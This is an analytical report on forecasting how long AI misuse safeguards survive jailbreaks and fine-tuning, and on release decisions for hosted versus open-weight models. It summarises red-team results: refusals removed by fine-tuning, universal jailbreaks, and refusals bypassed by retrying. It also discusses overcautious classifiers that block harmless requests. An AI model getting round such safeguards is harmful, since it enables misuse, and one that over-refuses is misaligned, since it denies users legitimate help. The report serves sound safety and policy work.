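All twelve of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed, so the share that held is zero. Zero is a bad starting point, because no later evidence could raise it. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a small positive number instead. If s of n comparable safeguards proved robust, the chance that the next one is robust is

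(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0 and n = 12, the chance is 1/14, or about 7%.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains the reasoning behind the rule with an urn that holds white and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws balls one at a time, replacing each before the next draw. Before the first draw, every proportion is equally likely. Twelve white balls in a row make it very unlikely that half the balls are black, but an urn with 5% black balls would produce such a run more than half the time. Averaging over all the proportions, weighted by how likely each makes the twelve white draws, gives a 1/14 chance that the next ball is black. Adding one imaginary robust safeguard and one imaginary broken one to the record gives the same result.

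Treating every proportion as equally likely is a choice of prior, the belief a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence. A forecaster with a different prior would add different numbers of imaginary cases.

| Prior | Imaginary cases added | Chance that the next is robust after 12 breaks in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expects that nearly all hold or nearly all fail | ½ robust, ½ broken | 3.8% |
| Expects one in ten to hold | 1 robust, 9 broken | 4.5% |
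| Laplace's rule | 1 robust, 1 broken | 7.1% |
| Firmly expects half to hold | 5 robust, 5 broken | 22.7% |

The choice of past cases can matter as much as the prior. Attackers restored the harmful behavior in seven of the eight safeguards built into model weights, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 2/10 chance of lasting, or 20%. Related failures are also weaker evidence than separate ones. If the twelve broken defenses had only four distinct weaknesses, a cautious forecaster might treat them as four cases and start at 1/6, or 17%.

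A developer can apply the same rule to its own successes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply it to a method of writing software that has succeeded all n times so far, and get a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. A company whose three earlier safeguards all held could claim an 80% chance that its fourth will hold. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably too high, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and nobody has a good measure of similarity.

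### Learning from failed attacks

Each serious attack that fails makes it more likely that the safeguard is robust. Let p be the starting chance that it is robust, q the chance that one serious attack breaks a breakable safeguard, and k the number of independent attacks that have failed. The updated chance is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^k)

The term (1 − q)^k is the chance that a breakable safeguard survives all k attacks by luck.

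Suppose there are 1,400 safeguards, of which 100 are robust and 1,300 breakable, so that p is 1/14. If q is 0.7, one attack on each safeguard breaks 910 and leaves 390 breakable ones standing. The 100 robust safeguards then make up 20% of the 490 survivors. A second attack leaves 117 breakable safeguards and raises the robust share to 46%. A third leaves about 35 and raises it to 74%. The share rises because the breakable safeguards drop out, not because any safeguard becomes stronger.

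These results depend heavily on q, as the next table shows for the same starting chance of 1/14.

| Chance that one attack breaks a breakable safeguard | After 1 failed attack | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 46% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 88% | 99% |

Three failed attacks are strong evidence that a safeguard will last if the attackers would usually succeed, but they hardly change the forecast if the attackers are weak. To estimate q, a forecaster can count the serious attacks that succeeded and failed against safeguards that eventually broke. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so this estimate will tend to be too high. If the record includes seven successes in ten attacks but omits ten more failures, the true q is 0.35 rather than 0.7, and three failed attacks bring the chance that the safeguard lasts to 22% instead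 of 74%.

The developer's own tests should usually not count toward k. Nearly every defense in the reference class had passed its developer's tests before outsiders broke it, so the 7% already reflects those tests. Attacks add new evidence only if they go beyond what the earlier defenses had survived at the same stage.

### Attacks that resemble one another

Multiplying by (1 − q) for each attack assumes that, if a safeguard is breakable, one attack's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will work. Three versions of the same attack violate this assumption because they depend on the same weakness. Suppose the first version has a 70% chance of breaking a breakable safeguard, but if it fails, the other two have only a 5% chance each. A breakable safeguard then survives all three with probability 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 27%. After all three fail, the chance that the safeguard is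 robust is 22%, barely more than the 20% after a single failed attack. The three versions together provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent attacks.

The results of attacks by separate teams can also be related. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently and combine the answers, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments this helped much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it. Weaknesses in safeguards also vary in how hard they are to find, so when one skilled team finds nothing, the weakness may be hard enough that other skilled teams will miss it too.

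Suppose that half of the 1,300 breakable safeguards are easy targets, with q = 0.7, and half are hard ones, with q = 0.1. Three failed attacks eliminate nearly all the easy targets but leave about 474 of the 650 hard ones. A survivor then has a 17% chance of being robust, compared with 74% if every breakable safeguard were an easy target. Ten more attacks would break about 55% of the survivors, compared with 26% in the simpler case. Passing a few good tests therefore does little to distinguish a robust safeguard from one with a weakness that takes longer to find.

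### Forecasting from hours of attack

Counting attacks works badly when their lengths range from an afternoon to a month. We can instead measure effort in hours and estimate the hazard, the chance that an unbroken safeguard breaks in the next hour of attack. Let λ be the hazard, e the hours of attack survived so far and E the hours still to come. The derivation assumes that the hazard is constant but unknown.

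1. At a constant hazard λ, the chance of surviving e hours is exp(−λe). With λ = 0.01, for example, a safeguard has a 67% chance of surviving 40 hours.
2. A forecaster with no idea what the hazard is can start by treating every value of λ as equally likely. This is the vague prior.
3. After e hours without a break, high hazards have become less plausible. The weight on each λ is now e × exp(−λe), where the factor e makes the weights add up to one.
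4. The chance of surviving E more hours is the average of exp(−λE) under these weights:

∫₀^∞ e · exp(−λe) · exp(−λE) dλ = e / (e + E)

A safeguard that has survived 40 hours of attack and faces 400 more has a 40/440 chance of lasting, or 9%. One that has survived 4,000 hours and faces 400 more has a 4,000/4,400 chance, or 91%. A safeguard that faces as many hours of attack as it has already survived always has a 50% chance.

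Littlewood and Strigini derived this result for software that must almost never fail. Civil aircraft are commonly allowed no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A tester who starts with a vague prior would have to watch a program run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion.

They also give a general formula for forecasters who know something in advance:

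((b + e) / (b + e + E))^a

The numbers a and b describe the prior. When a is 1, b is the number of hours within which half of the safeguards would break. The vague prior has a = 1 and b = 0, so it gives great weight to safeguards that break almost at once. If past cases suggest b = 200 instead, the forecast for the safeguard that has lasted 40 hours rises from 9% to 37.5%, while the forecast for the one that has lasted 4,000 hours hardly changes, from 90.9% to 91.3%. After a short test, the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

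The same is true whenever the test is much shorter than the period the forecast covers. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the tester wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. With the prior they chose, the tester must have believed before the test that the chance was about 46%, so the test raised it by only four points.

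Anthropic's contests are a real case to try the vague formula on. The prototype classifiers survived about 3,000 hours of attack with no universal jailbreak, and the public then spent about 3,700 hours attacking the next version. The formula gives that version a 45% chance (3,000/6,700) of surviving that long, and the version broke. One result cannot show whether 45% was a good forecast. The second version was also less restrictive, so the hours spent on the prototype were weaker evidence about it than the formula assumes.

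Hours of testing are informative only if the tests resemble the attacks that will follow. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one setting does not predict its reliability in another. Thousands of hours of testing with typed prompts should therefore be included in e for a forecast about typed prompts, but not for one about people who download the weights and fine-tune them.

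The calculation is also harder when a developer fixes each weakness as someone finds it. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed failures during the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that were easiest to trigger were fixed first, so later repairs removed faults that rarely caused failures and improved the program less. Repairs can also introduce new faults. After a major patch to a hosted model, a cautious forecaster should restart e at zero and use the earlier record only to choose the prior.

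### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning hazards. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit had no special place in the Wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of its life. In that case, the Wall would stand for roughly another 2.7 to 24 years, which is between one third and three times its age when he visited. It fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

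Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, states Gott's rule in general form. The chance that something's remaining life will be at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). If e is its present age and E is the further time it must last, then Y = E/e and the chance is e/(e + E).

Caves, a physicist, argues that Gott's reasoning does not justify the predictions he draws from it. If we know that something is in progress but not how old it is, its age is equally likely to be any fraction of its total life. Once we learn its age, the forecast should depend on how long such things usually last. A concert that always runs for two hours has 30 minutes left after an hour and a half, regardless of Gott's rule.

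In 1996, Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculates that giving every club the same chance each year puts the figure at 26%, and the White Sox did win in 2005. The number of rivals a team has is a more useful guide than the length of its wait. Likewise, a forecaster who knows how quickly similar safeguards broke should use that record rather than Gott's rule, which Caves would use only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale.

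Gott's rule also fails when the forecast is not made at a random point in the safeguard's life. Developers make forecasts at launch, when a safeguard's age is close to zero, and the rule would give a day-old safeguard an even chance of breaking by tomorrow. Even when the rule applies, its estimates can be too wide to use. For a safeguard that has lasted a year, the 95% range for its remaining life is about nine days to 39 years.

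The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have more time left. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this can happen even when surviving doesn't make a thing stronger. A sample of an unknown radioactive material decays at a fixed rate, but the longer an observer waits without seeing a decay, the more likely it is that the rate is low. An open-weight safeguard is similar, because nothing that happens after release can strengthen the copies people have downloaded.

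Ord shows that the effect can persist when the hazard rises, provided it rises slowly enough, for example in proportion to time or the square of time. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, which may be why old people don't have longer futures than young ones. Falling prices for automated attacks could make the hazard to safeguards grow this way. Suppose AI agents make 100 attempts on a safeguard in its first year, and the number grows tenfold every year. Having survived the first year, the safeguard has a 100/1,100 chance of surviving the second, or 9%. If it does, its chance of surviving the third is 1,100/11,100, or 10%. Counting years instead of attempts would give 50% and 67%.

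The Lindy effect also weakens if the hazard cannot fall below some known minimum. Suppose experts agree that any safeguard of a certain kind will break at least once per 10,000 hours of attack on average. The forecast then becomes e/(e + E) × exp(−E/10,000). A safeguard that has survived e = 40,000 hours of attack has a 29% chance of surviving another E = 10,000, compared with 80% under the vague prior alone.

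### Survival curves

The earlier formulas use one safeguard's history to forecast how long it will last. A survival curve instead shows what share of a reference class was still unbroken at each age. The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, includes each censored case, such as a safeguard that is still unbroken, for as long as its record lasts.

At each age when a break occurs, the forecaster divides the number of breaks by the number of safeguards still under observation just before that age. Subtracting the result from one gives the share that survived that age, and multiplying together the shares up to a given age gives the height of the curve at that age. In an invented example of six safeguards, three broke after 2, 4 and 9 months, and the other three are unbroken at 5, 12 and 20 months.

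| Month | Event | Under observation just before | Share surviving the event | Estimated share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Break | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | Break | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 5 | Record ends | 4 | No change | 67% |
| 9 | Break | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 12 | Record ends | 2 | No change | 44% |
| 20 | Record ends | 1 | No change | 44% |

The estimated chance of lasting a year is 44%. It would be 50% (3 out of 6) if we counted the five-month-old safeguard as having survived the whole year, and 40% (2 out of 5) if we left it out. The curve also gives the chance that a safeguard that has already survived for some time will last longer. For example, one that has reached five months has a 44/67 chance, or about two in three, of reaching twelve.

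With only six cases, the standard error on the 44% is 22 percentage points, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The curve also provides no estimate beyond month 20. The method assumes that safeguards whose records end early would have lasted as well as those that remain. This assumption fails if developers withdraw safeguards after privately discovering a weakness, because those safeguards would probably have broken soon. If the record includes hours of attack, the horizontal axis should show those instead of months.

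The cryptographic competition described earlier gives a rough survival curve for 69 designs published at the same time. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count 8 that researchers had attacked by the end of 2017, within days of publication. A talk at the hacker conference 35C3 (2018) put the number at 22 by late December 2018. By November 2023, Bernstein counted 33 as broken. The share that survived was therefore about 88% after a few days, 68% after a year and 52% after six years. The three counts use slightly different definitions, but they clearly show that the weakest designs failed very quickly and the rest failed much more slowly.

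The vague formula underestimates how long designs in this record lasted. When the first round ended after about 13 months, 48 designs were unbroken. The formula would have given each an 18% chance of lasting the 58 months until November 2023, but 36 of the 48 (75%) did. Part of the gap may be because designs that had left the competition received less attention. Yet even among the 28 designs that NIST selected for further study, 64% lasted. The vague prior assumes that every safeguard will eventually break, so it underestimates survival when some members of the class are robust or nearly so.

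### How much the assumptions matter

A better forecast allows for both robust and breakable safeguards. Let b be the number of hours within which half of the breakable ones would fall. A breakable safeguard then survives e hours of attack with probability b/(b + e), which takes the place of (1 − q)^k in the earlier update. The chance r that a safeguard is robust after surviving e hours is

r = p / (p + (1 − p) · b / (b + e))

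and the chance that it survives E more is

r + (1 − r) · (b + e) / (b + e + E)

The first term covers the possibility that the safeguard is robust, and the second the possibility that it is breakable but lasts anyway.

If p = 1/14 and b = 20, a breakable safeguard has about a 5% chance of surviving 400 hours of attack. A safeguard that survives that long therefore has a 62% chance of being robust, up from 7% at the start. The first row of the table gives the prospects for such a safeguard. Each of the next six rows changes one assumption, and the last row changes three.

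| Change in assumptions | Survives the next 400 hours | Survives the next 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 65% |
| 20% of comparable safeguards are robust | 92% | 86% |
| No comparable safeguard is robust | 51% | 10% |
| Half of breakable safeguards last 200 hours | 68% | 29% |
| Only 100 of the 400 test hours explored new ideas | 47% | 34% |
| Later attackers achieve ten times as much per hour | 65% | 62% |
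| 10% chance that someone has already broken it in secret | 73% | 59% |
| None is robust, 100 useful test hours, and tenfold attackers | 3% | 0.3% |

Over a long period, the forecast depends most on whether any safeguard of this kind can be robust. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under their two assumptions. A forecaster who accepts these arguments should set p to zero for tamper resistance or watermark removal, which lowers the chance of surviving 4,000 more hours from 65% to 10%. Bernstein objects to a similar model of cryptography, in which every cryptosystem can be broken given enough time, because a break confirms the model and survival can always be explained by saying that nobody has searched for long enough. A forecaster therefore needs a reason other than the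 record of breaks to set p to zero.

In the fourth row, making breakable safeguards tougher lowers the forecast, because surviving 400 hours is then weaker evidence that a safeguard is robust. If half of all breakable safeguards last 200 hours, a third of them will last 400, so the test does little to separate them from the robust ones.

Treating dependent attacks as independent is probably the most common source of false confidence. In the table, cutting the useful hours from 400 to 100 lowers the chance of surviving the next 400 hours from 81% to 47%. Forecasters rarely know how much of an attack was repetition, so they should calculate the chance for several values of useful hours and report the range.

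Rising attacker skill matters less in the table only because the calculation assumes that a robust safeguard will withstand any future attacker. A safeguard that looks robust today may only be able to withstand today's methods. If no safeguard is robust, attackers who achieve ten times as much per hour lower a safeguard's chance of surviving the next 400 hours from 51% to 10%.

Biased records can make the forecast wrong in either direction. Hidden breaks and an inflated q make the forecast too high, while researchers' preference for weak targets lowers p and makes it too low. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and collecting more cases in the same way won't remove them.

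### Public forecasts

Few people have published numerical forecasts about AI safeguards, and fewer have reported how those forecasts turned out. The best documented come from a 2021 contest organized by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's group. Professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best AI results on four benchmarks. They expected the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures under attack to be 70.4% by June 2022.

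Steinhardt's review of the first year, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports that progress on this benchmark was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected, though within the range they had considered plausible. On the other three benchmarks, which measured what AI systems can do, progress was faster than they expected. On a test of competition mathematics, for example, they expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. One year of results on one defensive benchmark is weak evidence, but it fits the view that even paid forecasters can be too optimistic about defenses.

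The circuit-breakers paper of June 2024 led a program director at a British research agency to predict that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year. Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024) let people bet play money on a version of this prediction, which would count as correct if three respected experts said publicly that the problem was solved in principle. Supporters pointed out that three models built with circuit breakers and related techniques were still unbroken in a contest with about 500 entrants. A critic replied that the models also refused harmless requests, such as one for instructions on growing roses. By December 17, traders put the chance at 4%. Only two weeks remained by then, so that price is weak evidence of how well they had judged the question in June.

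In another play-money market, Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, people bet on when a leading open-weight model would withstand both jailbreaks and prompt injection. In September 2025, traders put the chance at 22% by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. Only a handful of people had traded, so these figures reflect a few personal opinions more than a consensus. They also look high compared with the record. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported that each of the 21 open-weight models they tested failed against at least one attack, although their attackers could change the weights as well as the prompts.

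Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score. In Manifold's *By March, will >10 agent on moltbook be jailbroken* (2026), traders bet on whether more than ten agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would be jailbroken into sharing sensitive information. One commenter reported that several agents had posted passwords and access keys in public, but that some had done so without anyone attacking them. The traders had not settled on a definition that would determine whether those agents counted.

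With so few public results, forecasters have to build their own record. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and a break as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a safeguard a 74% chance of surviving scores 0.07 if it survives and 0.55 if it breaks. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average over a few dozen safeguards is worse than that would do better to answer 50% every time than to use the formulas.

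## Deciding whether to release a model that depends on the safeguard

A safeguard with an even chance of breaking within six months may be good enough for a hosted model and much too weak for an open-weight one, because only the host can respond to a break. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in under three weeks. It could also block all access to the model in the meantime, as it did under a government order. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that a developer permanently loses such options once it releases the weights.

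Repairing a hosted model has limits too. It doesn't take back instructions that an attacker has already obtained, and it can't begin until the developer learns of the break. A forecaster should therefore measure repair time from the first successful attack, which may come long before the first report.

### How long the safeguard has to last

A safeguard stops mattering once attackers can get the same help from another model that lacks working protection. It also matters much less once society has adapted enough that the help no longer does much damage. The safeguard therefore needs to last from the model's release until one of these happens.

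AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that this time runs out because the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly, even though training the best model of the day costs more each year. Preventing everyone from getting a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would eventually mean policing ordinary computers. Toner would instead use the time to prepare, for example by helping infrastructure companies improve their security, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

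AISI has measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

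Later measurements broadly agree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched the closed Claude model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 appeared.

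The lag is an average over uneven progress, so it can mislead a developer about a particular model. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with a US government testing center, found that Moonshot's previous model was still significantly below the newest closed models. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need a separate estimate.

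Defenders can do a lot in a few months, though perhaps not enough. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders before attackers had anything comparable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks.

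Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Open-weight models had caught up before software companies eliminated the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users.

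A developer deciding how long a safeguard must last should lean toward the longer estimates. A safeguard with a 10% chance of breaking each month has a 66% chance of lasting four months but only a 48% chance of lasting seven.

### One forecast, two decisions

Suppose a developer has a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks, and expects a comparable unprotected model to appear in six months. At the start of each month, an unbroken safeguard has a 10% chance of breaking. Misuse does an average of $10 million of harm in each month the safeguard is broken, and releasing the model is worth $2 million a month to its users. These figures are invented, and the calculation counts harm and benefit only for the six months.

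If the developer hosts the model, it can repair each break in half a month, after which the monthly chance of a break is again 10%. Exposure therefore averages 0.05 months per month, or 0.3 months over the whole period. The expected harm is $3 million and the benefit is $12 million, so the release has an expected net benefit of $9 million.

If the developer releases the weights, the first break lasts for the rest of the period. The chance that the safeguard has been broken rises from 10% in the first month to 19% in the second and 47% by the sixth. Adding up the chances for all six months gives an expected 1.78 months of exposure and $17.8 million of harm. With the same safeguard and forecast, the release now has an expected net loss of $5.8 million.

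The next table shows the net result in millions of dollars when one assumption changes.

| Change in assumptions | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9.0 | −5.8 |
| Repairs take three months | −1.1 | −5.8 |
| Misuse does $1 million of harm a month | +11.7 | +10.2 |
| Misuse does $100 million of harm a month | −18.0 | −166.3 |
| The safeguard has to last two months | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| The safeguard has to last a year | +18.0 | −31.4 |

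Hosting the model is much safer than releasing its weights only if the developer notices breaks and repairs them quickly. If repairs take three months, even the hosted release does more harm than good. If the safeguard must last longer, the case for releasing the weights weakens most, because an early break then exposes the public for longer.

A developer may not need a precise forecast if it knows roughly how much harm misuse would do. Under the original assumptions, hosting the model is worthwhile if misuse does less than $40 million of harm a month, and releasing the weights is worthwhile if it does less than about $6.7 million. A developer that is sure the harm would be under $1 million or over $100 million a month doesn't need to know whether the monthly chance of a break is 8% or 12%.

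Different kinds of harm can have the same average. An expected harm of $10 million a month could come from steady fraud or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a $10 billion disaster. A developer might reasonably refuse to risk the disaster even if the expected benefit of release exceeds the expected harm, especially since many of the victims would never have used the model.

The example also favors the open-weight release because it gives both versions the same chance of breaking, even though attackers who hold the weights have more options. If attackers break the open-weight safeguard on the first day, the expected harm rises to $60 million, and the release is worthwhile only if misuse does less than $2 million of harm a month.

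### Testing the model without its safeguard

OpenAI made roughly that assumption about its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

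In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI simulated an attack on an open-weight model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and preserved its abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking challenges.

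On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than the hosted o3 model on one test and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. The version trained for hacking improved little, and no version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, and the company released it.

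This decision depended on a forecast that attackers would not get much more out of the weights than OpenAI had, rather than on how long the refusals would last. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why attackers might get more. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and an attacker could train the model further on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also apply any training method invented after August 2025 to the same weights.

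The approach can justify releasing a model that is fairly harmless without its safeguards, but it can't make a dangerous model safe. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and wrote that safe releases would then probably require new methods.

They also saw a problem with comparing each release to the open models already available. If every developer goes only slightly further than the last, open models can become dangerous without any single release looking like a large step. The same problem arises when developers decide how long a safeguard must last. A developer may argue that two months is enough because a rival will soon release a comparable model, and the rival may be making the same argument. Developers therefore also need a limit on absolute risk, whatever other companies have released.

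### Layers, safety margins and stages

When a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, developers can try to make breaks rarer and less useful. Anthropic protected Fable 5 with several layers of defense, including refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of how people had used the model.

Fable 5's classifiers had a wider safety margin than those of any earlier Anthropic model. This made minor jailbreaks less useful, but it also made the classifiers block harmless requests more often. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocked even more of them during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so users often still got an answer.

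Staged release shortens the time an open-weight safeguard has to last. In the example above, the developer could host the model for four months and release the weights with two months of the required lifetime left. The hosted stage would be worth a net $6 million and the open-weight stage $1.1 million, for a total of $7.1 million. Hosting throughout would be worth $9 million, and releasing the weights at once would lose $5.8 million. If users valued having the weights at an extra $1 million a month, staged release would be worth about as much as hosting throughout.

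Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, used a much shorter stage. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Only selected security partners had access in the meantime. Two weeks may be enough to fix a defect in the safeguards, but is much shorter than a lag of four to seven months.

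Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it competes with Z.ai and was comparing the model with its own products. But AISI, which has no such interest, found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other recent open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but retrying a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

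A release can also be staged by user. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes stricter conditions for more capable models and suggests that developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Fewer people could then attack the safeguard, but a single leaked copy would make the release as irreversible as any other.

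### A safety case with a response plan

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer of a hosted model. The developer must show that the model adds no more than a stated amount of risk, even though attackers will keep looking for ways around its safeguards.

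The developer first hires skilled people to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes them. It then adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as having to open a new account under a false identity after a ban. The total is an estimate of how much work the safeguards add for an attacker.

The next step turns that extra work into risk. Let *a* be the number of people who attempt an attack each year, *D* the damage from one success, *f(t)* the distribution of how long they are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after spending time *t*. The expected damage per year is

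a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards reduce *p(t)* by making attackers spend part of their time on jailbreaks. Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and each needs three months with an unprotected model to have a 5% chance of success. If half are willing to spend three months, we should expect 0.5 successes a year. If jailbreaking adds two months and only a tenth are willing to spend five months, we should expect 0.1. The developer then subtracts the successes that would have happened without the model, since it is responsible only for the increase.

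The same model can also be used to estimate how quickly the developer has to respond to a break. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With the example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could repair the AI model or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time. The worked release decision above leaves out this delay, so it overstates the harm from hosted models if attacks take months to prepare.

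Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, and a real developer would have to justify its own and keep testing after release. Their hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks, watches black markets and updates its defenses every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit and repairs aren't working, it restricts access to the model.

This plan doesn't work when an attacker can do great damage within days or with only a few answers, because the harm would come before the repair. It also depends on expert guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, which Clymer and colleagues call highly uncertain. Nor does it work for released weights, because the developer can't ban users, update their copies or restrict access.

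### The cost of caution to users

When developers plan for a safeguard to fail, much of the burden falls on people who would never misuse the model. They get refusals, delays and weaker models. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than control resting with a few closed-model companies. AISI lists other benefits of open weights, such as keeping data private, adapting a model to a specific task and relying on a version that its developer can't change or withdraw. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced models.

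A developer that expects a safeguard to fail can still release the model. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss-120b's refusals and released it anyway. Restrictions can also be narrow and temporary. Toner opposes indefinite limits on access but supports delaying the spread of a dangerous ability while people prepare for it.

Developers can also check whether a restriction is worth its cost. In the hosted example, suppose a safety margin reduces the model's value to users by 10%, or $1.2 million over six months, and halves the chance of a break. The margin is just worthwhile because it prevents $1.5 million of expected harm. If misuse did only $5 million of harm a month, the margin would prevent $0.75 million and the developer should drop it. Clymer and colleagues similarly say that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

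The objection is therefore strongest against restrictions that nobody has measured or that have no end date. Once attackers can get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking harmless requests still hinders users but protects hardly anyone.

### What to publish with a claim of robustness

A developer that calls a safeguard robust should publish enough information for outsiders to forecast how long it will last and to recognize when it has been broken. The table gives an invented example for a hosted model.

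| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer who spends up to 200 skilled hours and $20,000 cannot find one technique that gets detailed answers to more than half of 50 test questions about biological weapons |
| Effort survived | 1,200 hours by three outside teams that knew the design, plus $60,000 of automated attacks |
| Known gaps | Nine narrow jailbreaks, two of them unrepaired; no tests in languages other than English; no protection against help with cyberattacks |
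| Next test | Four months after release, or sooner if someone breaks a similar safeguard |

The four months come from the survival formula with a vague prior, which gives a safeguard an even chance of surviving as many more hours of attack as it has already survived. If the developer expects outsiders to spend 300 hours a month attacking the model, it should expect them to match the original 1,200 hours in four months. The original tests are little help in predicting whether the safeguard will last much beyond that point. If the model becomes popular and attackers spend 1,200 hours on it in the first month, the developer should test the safeguard again at the end of that month.

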